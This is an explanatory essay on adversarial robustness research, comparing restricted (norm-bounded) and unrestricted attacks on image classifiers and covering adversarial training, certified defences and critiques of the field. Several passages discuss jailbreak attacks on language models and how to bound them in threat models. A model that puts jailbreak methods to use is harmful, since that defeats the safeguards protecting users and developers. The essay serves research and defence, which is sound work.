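# Restricted and unrestricted attacks as a research strategy for making AI models safe

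## Threat models and the ways to restrict them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that simple statistical spam filters could be made to fail this way, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. The field now studies chatbots as well as image classifiers.

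Researchers who want models to withstand attacks have to choose which attacks to study. Restricted attacks are easy to define and check. For example, a researcher can change every pixel of a photograph by a barely visible amount and see whether the classifier still gives the right answer. Real adversaries don't follow such limits. They crop or repaint images, lie, or type whatever comes to mind, and nobody can list every possible attack in advance. A defence against restricted attacks may therefore be of little use outside the laboratory, but work on unrestricted attacks may never produce a result that a second laboratory can confirm.

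### Four things to restrict

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model fail. Some writers, including NIST, also require it to resemble an ordinary input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) leave out that condition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. For them, what matters is that an adversary supplied the input, whatever it looks like. This broader definition has the advantage of covering a prompt typed from scratch as well as a doctored photograph.

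A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one it may be impossible to disprove the defence by experiment. If the builders claim that their defence withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that succeeds with a larger change is informative but does not disprove the claim.

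Threat models differ in four respects, and a researcher can restrict any of them without restricting the rest. Most papers restrict the inputs. In a restricted threat model, the attacker may use only inputs from a defined set, usually small changes to a given input, whereas in an unrestricted one the attacker may submit any input the system accepts.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker can only query the model repeatedly and read its outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. For language models, the survey *SoK* (2026) assumes a black-box attacker can see refusals, revise the prompt and practise on other models. Carlini and colleagues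 hold that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. Only small, replaceable secrets, such as a cryptographic key, may stay hidden. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, think this is too strict for chatbots, because companies can keep the parameters secret and anyone who obtained them could simply retrain the model to stop refusing instead of writing clever prompts.

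The order of moves affects what each side knows about the other. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of what it produces and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues consider a significant advantage. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and build an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues give very little weight to a defence that has been tested only against ready-made attacks.

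The attacker's budget can be money, time, computing power or the number of queries they can make before their account is closed. These budgets vary widely. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 model evaluations when they tested defences for language models.

A threat model also defines what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. For a malware detector, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. When the failure is harder to define, researchers need a catastrophe predicate, which is a rule for deciding whether an input and output together count as the failure to avoid. Human judges often apply this rule. With language models, the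 usual failure is a jailbreak, a prompt or method that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or added safeguards to block. A developer can narrow the definition of success further by paying only for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many or all of a set of forbidden requests.

"Unrestricted" normally refers only to the inputs. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could send any image to a classifier that had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain when unsure. The attackers had the code and the trained model, and they moved after the defenders. But each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, because people had to look at every one. An attack succeeded only if the model confidently gave the wrong label to an image that all the human judges found unambiguous.

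### Five rules for the inputs

Between a barely altered photograph and "anything at all" there is a good deal of room. Gilmer and colleagues describe five rules, which run roughly from the tightest to the loosest:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input drawn at random and may change it only in ways that a human cannot detect. The textbook case is a photograph with altered pixels that looks identical to the original.
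- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives the starting input, but may change it as much as they like so long as the content survives. Somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, and the viewers will put up with it if they can still follow the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make up any input that would look real to a human. People on a list of banned visitors might disguise their faces to get past a recognition camera while guards watch the entrance.
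- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make up any input that carries a certain content or does a certain job. A spam email can say anything, but it has to deliver the advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything. A thief with a stolen phone can hold whatever they like in front of its face-recognition lock.

Only the two perturbation rules start from an input that the attacker did not choose, because a "small change" has to be measured against an original. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would have to meet the indistinguishable rule, which is part of their criticism of the field. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) uses a stop sign to illustrate the difference between altering an existing input and making a new one. An attacker can put stickers on an existing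 sign, or can manufacture a new one, with different lettering or a smaller size, that people still read as a stop sign but the classifier does not. The paper formally defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement. Perturbation-based examples are the subset that lie within a small distance of a correctly classified test image.

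The bird-or-bicycle contest does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its attackers could submit anything, but a winning image had to show a bird or a bicycle, a requirement that closely resembles the content-constrained rule. Such a condition can be written as a limit on inputs or on outcomes, and the choice is partly a matter of convention.

### The standard restricted game

Most research on defending image classifiers has used one restricted game. The attacker receives an image and adds a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size, by a fixed mathematical measure, stays under a set limit. The attacker's problem is then

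$$\delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \,\le\, \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of numbers, and *y* is its correct label. δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds to *x*, a list of the same length. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from *y*. The double bars stand for the norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size. "Arg max" means the δ that gives the highest loss, so the formula picks the change within the limit that makes the model most wrong.

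The value of *p* determines how the size of a change is measured. With *p* = 2, the size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. With *p* = 0, it is how many numbers changed. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the last of these rulers with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The limit is written as a fraction because dividing these numbers by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale, each number may change by up to 8, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to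 128. All 3,072 numbers may change at once, each in its own direction, so the classifier can label a picture as a deer when people still see a horse.

Most of the numbers in a photograph can take 17 possible values, so the number of allowed versions can have up to 3,780 digits, which is too many to try. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random allowed change. It calculates which way to move each number to raise the loss, moves them all a little, trims back any that have passed the limit, and repeats.

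Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, usually repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as the same game with the defender added:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \,\le\, \epsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters and 𝔼 for an average over images and their labels. The attacker makes the loss inside the brackets as high as the rules permit, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps, the resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran against it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under a standard set of attacks, and RobustBench,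 a public leaderboard, still listed their model first in April 2026.

Because the set of allowed inputs is defined exactly, defenders can sometimes produce a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the set makes the model fail.

These norms only approximate how different two images look to people. Sliding a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. A change that is small under a norm can also alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that humans would score only about 90% on the whole test, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their labels. The original label is still right for the rest, and the method depends on this because it lets a computer mark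 the test without asking anyone what each altered image shows.

### Distance between texts

Text has no measure of edit size that reliably tracks changes in meaning. Inserting "not" after "should" in the dosage instruction "You should double the dose after a week" adds only four characters, including the space, but reverses the instruction. "From day eight, take twice as much" means the same as the original but shares no words with it. Any measure that counts altered letters or words will therefore rate the dangerous reversal as tiny and the faithful paraphrase as huge. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) identifies paraphrase as the direct counterpart of invisible noise in an image, but sets it aside as hard to automate because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Text is also discrete, so no word is close to "week" in the way that a pixel value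 of 121 is close to 120. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) observes that this makes it awkward both to measure the distance between texts and to search for a nearby adversarial one.

The obvious fix is to measure meaning instead of spelling. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. But many of these models handle negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a simple negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored as nearly equivalent. Eight of nine models rated the headline closer to the negation, in one case by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth gave a tie. That example was hand-picked, and the models did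 better over a larger set of near-equivalent pairs, rating the negation closer in about 23% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports the same problem with a long sentence about grants and a harmless rewording, whose similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.98 when one of the two is negated. This happens because the models learn to represent words by the contexts in which they appear, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, and a statement and its denial appear in nearly the same contexts.

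Further training improves the scores on negation. But a threat model needs a distance measure for which a small distance reliably means that two inputs have the same answer, and an attacker will search for the pairs where the measure is wrong.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four criteria for an altered text: whether it keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, overlaps with the original in its characters, and avoids arousing a reader's suspicion. Human judges rated how well two published attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms preserved meaning. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the pass mark of 4. Much of the models' apparent weakness had come from loose limits on the attacks. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits of the better-rated attack to match human judgement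 and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Attacks on chatbots are hard to restrict for reasons beyond measurement. A photograph of a horse has a right answer that small changes should preserve, but a jailbreak has no such original because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was. There is also little reason to keep the change invisible, since no person is checking the prompts, as Jain and colleagues note. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead, which is why they count model evaluations. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how improbable a prompt may be, judged by how often its short runs of words occur in a large body of text. Attacks adapted to that limit succeeded less often than the originals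 did without it, using the same amount of computing. Researchers can hold either limit constant when they compare defences, but a person or another model still has to judge the replies, because neither limit defines a good answer to a permitted prompt.

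## The case for starting with restricted attacks

Researchers who study restricted attacks do not claim that real attackers obey the limits. Carlini and colleagues write that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats, but recommend working on them anyway as "a useful exercise". Mądry and colleagues describe robustness against a well-defined class of attackers as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. The case for starting with restricted attacks rests partly on logic and partly on what researchers can do once they have defined the set of inputs.

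### A small problem inside a large one

An attacker who may submit any input may also submit a slightly altered photograph, so a model that fails on small changes also fails against an unrestricted attacker. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model that is not robust to small, norm-bounded changes is almost certainly not robust in more realistic settings either. Researchers can therefore use restricted attacks to learn that the unrestricted problem is unsolved without having to define that problem.

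The inference works in only one direction, because a model that withstands every small change may still fail on a cropped or repainted picture. Only experiments can show how much robustness carries over. The inference also assumes that both attackers have the same access and that the same outcome counts as failure. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend robustness to norm-bounded changes (the ℓp of the title) as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical settings. But they acknowledge the objection that this kind of test gives the attacker complete control over the input, which someone holding a sign up to a camera does not have. The outcomes can differ too, since a classifier that calls a frog a deer fails the laboratory test but may do no harm. So the argument is strong for anyone who wants a model that is right on every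 input, but weaker for a developer who only needs to prevent one kind of disaster.

Stanislav Fort, a computer-vision researcher, goes further and treats image attacks as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how, so engineers show a network labelled photographs and hope that it learns the same rule. They have to convey human values just as indirectly. In vision, the learned rule agrees with people almost all the time. But an image consists of thousands of numbers, and with so many possible images, failures can be too rare for random testing to find even though a deliberate search finds one close to almost any photograph. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a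 failure.

Fort expects general AI systems to have failures of this kind, and he thinks vision is the easier place to learn how to remove them, because the task is narrower and has established benchmarks. If researchers cannot get a machine to see as people do, they have little reason to expect success with values. But a solution for images might not carry over to values, because it might depend on what makes images easier, such as having a right answer for every picture.

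Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" and try to measure the mismatch between a network's classes and people's. For each class, they sampled images that a network assigned to it with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions those images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. The network's "cats" therefore fill nearly the whole space of images, including many that look like static to a person, and any picture of a truck has a "cat" close by. Real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 directions. Across 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer directions withstood attacks better, although even the most robust networks' classes varied in far more directions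 than photographs do. The comparison with photographs is somewhat imperfect, since people would also recognise many cats that nobody has photographed. Still, the paper tries to explain why small changes fool networks at all, and such an explanation might also apply to attacks that are not limited to small changes.

### What a defined set of inputs makes possible

Small changes to an image usually leave its original label correct. This matters even more for training than for testing, because adversarial training needs a correct label for every attacked image. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images and attacked them during training, which was far too many for people to check each label by hand.

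The subset argument applies only to altered images that still fit their labels, because a failure on an image that no longer does doesn't show whether the larger problem is solved. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 of these invalid images among the 2,629 that their network had misclassified. Three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, judged the images. An image counted as invalid if at most one of the four gave the original label and no human gave it with confidence.

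A numerical limit also makes a false claim of robustness easy to refute. Fort proposed a defence that combines a network's readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it within the standard limit of 8/255 and cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. They also corrected a bug in an earlier version of their evaluation, which had made the changes to images ten times larger than the defence allowed. Both the false claim and the bug could be identified because the permitted change was a number. If the claim had been that the defence withstands "realistic" attacks, each side could have disputed whether the other's images counted.

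Finally, when the set of allowed attacks is defined precisely, researchers can prove that no attack in it will change a model's answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers even attacks in the set that nobody has invented yet, while a failed attack shows only that the model resisted that one attack. Mangal and colleagues value certificates mainly because they end the cycle in which attackers break each new defence. They argue that nobody can certify the more natural claim that a model gives the same answer to all images that mean the same to a person. That would require a formal definition of similar meaning, and if a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

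### Training against the worst allowed change

To reduce the worst-case loss in their formula, Mądry and colleagues repeated four steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments:

1. Take a batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Attack each photograph with seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of which moves every number by 2, within the overall limit of 8.
3. Show the altered photographs to the network and calculate the loss against the original labels.
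4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. When a photograph comes round again, attack it afresh, because the network has changed and so has its weakest point.

Adjusting the network to handle one altered image in step 4 might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the network could then do even worse on another altered image. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that the adjustment does reduce this loss if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

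The method also depends on a strong attack in step 2. To test theirs, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using the same kind of gradient information would do much better. Their conjecture has held up fairly well. The network scored 45.8% under their own strongest attack, and the version on RobustBench scores 44.04% under a later, more varied set of attacks. Several rival defences on the same leaderboard score close to zero.

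Training against a one-step attack was not enough at this limit, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of images that the attack produced and had no robustness to the multi-step version. Small networks trained against the strong attack failed to learn and assigned every image to the same class, since separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single images. Adversarial training also made the large network less accurate on unaltered photographs. It labelled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

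If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But the search only estimates the worst case, so adversarial training alone does not produce a certificate of robustness.

### A certificate from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a certificate by changing how the classifier answers. They start from any classifier *f*, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier *g* that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

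$$g(x) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η (eta) is random noise that follows a bell curve, added separately to every number in the image, and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation. The answer *g*(*x*) is the class *c* that *f* gives most often. A small adversarial change hardly affects how often *f* gives each class, because the noise is much larger.

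If *f* gives the winning class with probability at least *p*, then *g* gives the same answer for every change whose straight-line length is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the standard bell curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. The formula gives a certificate only when *p* is above one half.

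Suppose σ is 0.5 and the image is a horse. The procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to estimate how often that class is predicted. If about 99,100 of these are classified as "horse", the researcher can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 0.99. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The defender knows only that *f* gives at most 1% of the noisy copies another label. In the worst case, that 1% lies beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the attacker's change. The boundary is then 2.326 standard deviations from the image, because 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The attacker has to move the image that whole distance before half of the noisy copies cross the boundary and the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed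 without knowing more about *f*.

On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a length of 1.16 allows the attacker to change 100 of the numbers by 29 each, or all 3,072 by 5 each, on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard game allows a change of 8 to every number, which has a length of about 1.74, so this certificate would not cover it. Higher confidence would increase the radius to only about 1.9 at this noise level, even if all 100,000 copies agreed.

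The method's main advantage is that it works with a base classifier of any size. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying larger radii reduced the networks' ordinary accuracy, from 67% at 0.5 to 44% at 3.0. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Despite the guarantee, an attacker can sometimes alter an image so that the vote is too close and the classifier abstains.

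Methods that prove robustness by analysing the network itself avoid the small chance of error from sampling, but they have remained limited to small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, whereas the record-holder on CIFAR-10 has 94 layers. One provable model on RobustBench has a guaranteed accuracy of 32.24% in the standard game and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

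### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score when a stronger attack on that network is known. The best entries in the standard game have developed as follows:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.78% | none |
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
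| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | real |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | real |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four, but has not changed since. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. A month later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 leaderboard models, none of them newer than 2024. The standstill may partly reflect a loss of interest, since the leaderboard contains only what people submit.

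Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on sets of synthetic images that varied in size and quality, then fitted curves that predict robustness from network size, dataset size and image quality. The curves helped them set the record, but the predicted robustness levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates to about a hundred million times the computing used in the whole study, but the conclusion that scale alone is a hopeless route does not depend on it.

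The human estimate of about 90% is almost exactly where the curves level off. It is based on three judges and assumes that people would correctly classify every image the network classified correctly. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points, so the invalid images explain why nobody can score 100% but not why networks do worse than people.

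People who favour starting with restricted attacks consider the slow progress informative in itself. The pictures are tiny, there are ten possible answers, and the defender knows exactly what the attacker may do. If a network still gets a quarter of the images wrong after years of work under these conditions, they argue, claims to have secured a system against any input deserve great suspicion. Nicholas Carlini, first author of the evaluation guide, compared image classification with language models in a 2024 talk quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). He said that image classification had a very simple objective and failures that were easy to find, yet more than 9,000 papers had produced hardly any effective defences. Fort also concludes that finding failures and training them away one at a time will not be enough, because there are too many of them.

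A sceptic can accept every number in the table and still conclude that the field should have worked on something else. Recent gains came largely from bigger networks and more synthetic images, which suggests that researchers were scaling up the same idea. Defended networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel calculated that the 98 models label 87.5% of these images correctly on average, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Mangal and colleagues concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences. On this view, the difficulty comes from how the problem is defined, and solving it would protect hardly anyone.

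We cannot choose between these readings from the record alone. It shows that the restricted problem is difficult, which both sides accept, but not whether the difficulty has the same source as the failures that matter in practice. Still, the disappointing results are so well documented that this counts in favour of restricted research. Because the rules stayed fixed, the scores of a network from 2017 and one from 2024 can be compared, and Bartoldson and colleagues could work out what improvement further scaling would bring.

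### Benefits outside security

Some of the claimed benefits apply even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues say that a deliberate search reveals rare failures that might one day happen by chance, and that the gap between human and machine performance under attack measures progress that ordinary accuracy does not capture. Mangal and colleagues add that engineers trying to prove that a whole machine is safe, such as a vehicle that steers by camera, get stronger guarantees when its vision model is more accurate. They also say that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust.

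The broadest claim is that robust networks learn better features, meaning the patterns in an image that a network relies on. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear with dogs, but no person would identify the animal that way. A network fooled by an adversarial change has the same fault in a purer form, since the change means nothing to a person but still determines the network's answer. Training a network to ignore such changes should push it towards features that people would recognise. Mangal and colleagues cite research linking robustness to more interpretable predictions, better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and easier adaptation to new tasks.

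The invalid images provide some direct evidence. In 39% of them, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most human judges made the same mistake as the network. To fool this network, the attack sometimes had to produce an image that also fooled people. Salvatore and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same thing. They generated images that a network would confidently assign to a class, and these began to match human perception only for the most robust networks, and only for the few classes whose dimension had fallen close to that of real photographs.

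## The case that restricted attacks distract from real ones

Gilmer and colleagues object to papers that study small changes and promise security, but not to research that uses small changes to build more accurate models or to compare networks with human vision. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences followed the rules of the standard norm-bounded game. Several of these papers described such attacks as a serious danger to commercial systems, so Gilmer and colleagues went through the examples researchers gave.

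### Attackers with easier options

The most common example was a stop sign with alterations so slight that only a self-driving car would misread it. But someone who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to be subtle. They can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A subtle alteration takes that knowledge and may still not work on the model in the car. Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions lack them, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car has to stay safe in these cases, so its designers must already allow for mistakes in sign detection. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the car would benefit from a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

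Malware authors write the whole program themselves, so they have no original to stay close to. The program only has to run and do its damage, and there are countless ways to write one that does. Some viruses already encrypt their main code and vary the routine that decrypts it. Yet at least two papers are about protecting malware detectors against an attacker who changes only a few of the features the detector examines.

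A pirate who streams a boxing match has an original to preserve, but can add a wide border or film a television screen without losing viewers. An impostor at a guarded door would rather wear a good prosthetic mask, which fools both the guard and the camera, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may check the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph prevents both the computer and the person from reading it.

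Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker escape notice for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will make a visible one, so defending only against invisible changes does not stop them.

Ad blocking may be an exception. A website's owner wants visitors to see an advertisement as the advertiser designed it, but wants a blocker that examines the page's images to miss it. Small changes suit this purpose well, although the owner could also redesign the advertisement. In slides about attacks on real systems, Carlini (2021) gives work on ad blocking full marks for new ideas, a real system and a threat model, but he concedes that norm-bounded changes don't matter for malware. One exception does little to defend such a large literature, and the criticism still applies to any paper that claims to protect a system without identifying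 who would attack it this way.

### Changes that people do not notice

Even if attackers did need invisible changes, a norm would be a poor way to define them. Shifting a photograph of a black railing against a white sky sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values along the railing's edges by 255, far beyond the standard limit of 8. Raising the limit to 255 would permit the shift, but also every other possible image. Straight-line distance has a similar problem, because images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged.

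Even an imperfect limit exposes insecure models, as defenders of the norm can reply, but a good score under it doesn't show that a model is secure. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained and that no attack within the limit had yet broken. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the network failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within six attempts.

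### Trying ordinary inputs until one fails

An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model makes a mistake. Any model that makes mistakes on ordinary images is vulnerable, and adversarial training often makes those mistakes more frequent. With the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker would need about 21 attempts on average to fool the normally trained network, but only about 8 to fool the adversarially trained one.

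People with no apparent expertise look for mistakes in AI models for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, have posted its mistakes on Twitter. The examples in the critique include a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagrees with this part of it and explains why in the paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. On most undefended networks, a single gradient step from almost any image leads to an error, which makes these errors easy to exploit even if they are a tiny share of all possible images. Goodfellow therefore wants developers to estimate how often they will face an attacker. He compares three networks under one norm-bounded attack. One defended network was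 a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended network was never the best choice.

The test set attack also works only if any error will do. The pirate needs to get one particular boxing match past the filter, so finding other videos that the filter misclassifies doesn't help. The charge is therefore strong for systems in which every error is harmful, but weaker when the attacker needs a specific one. In both cases, a defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs harms security, and a paper that proposes one should explain why the benefit outweighs that harm.

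### Models that miss changes of meaning

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that too much optimisation for small changes can do harm, not just fail to help. Most research on adversarial examples addresses classifiers that are too sensitive and change their answer when nothing meaningful has changed. A classifier can also be too insensitive and keep its answer when the image now shows something else. Training against norm-bounded changes teaches a network to give the same answer for everything within a fixed distance of an image. If some images within that distance show a different object, the network learns to get them wrong.

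For an image *x* with label *y*, the distance at which this begins is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here Δ is a change to the image, 𝒪 is the label that people would give the result, and ⊥ means that they cannot recognise anything in it. So ε\* is the size of the smallest change that turns the image into a recognisable picture of another class. Because norms match human vision poorly, some harmless changes are larger than ε\*. Any limit on the size of changes therefore has at least one of two problems. Those harmless changes may still fool a network trained with a limit below ε\*, while a network that meets a limit above ε\* must mislabel at least one picture that people can read correctly.

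Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that would solve this is as hard as the original task of labelling pictures. If a measure always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, a computer could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the closest labelled picture.

They tested the argument on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.4. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

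One of the tested networks had a valid certificate proving that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's images, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12%, about what random guessing would achieve. On the program's images whose meaning had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended networks, some of them built for other kinds of change, agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

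Networks trained with larger limits did worse, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that defended classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Ordinary testing on MNIST doesn't reveal the problem because the digits are all tidy and centred, and hardly any are close to the border between a 3 and a 5. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the insensitivity but did not remove it.

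These limits are large, since a change of 0.4 is almost 13 times the standard limit for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because networks had not achieved strong robustness on any other image collection. They also cite a contrary finding that robust networks are less likely than ordinary ones to represent two different objects almost identically in their internal layers. This fits the evidence that robust networks learn more human-like features.

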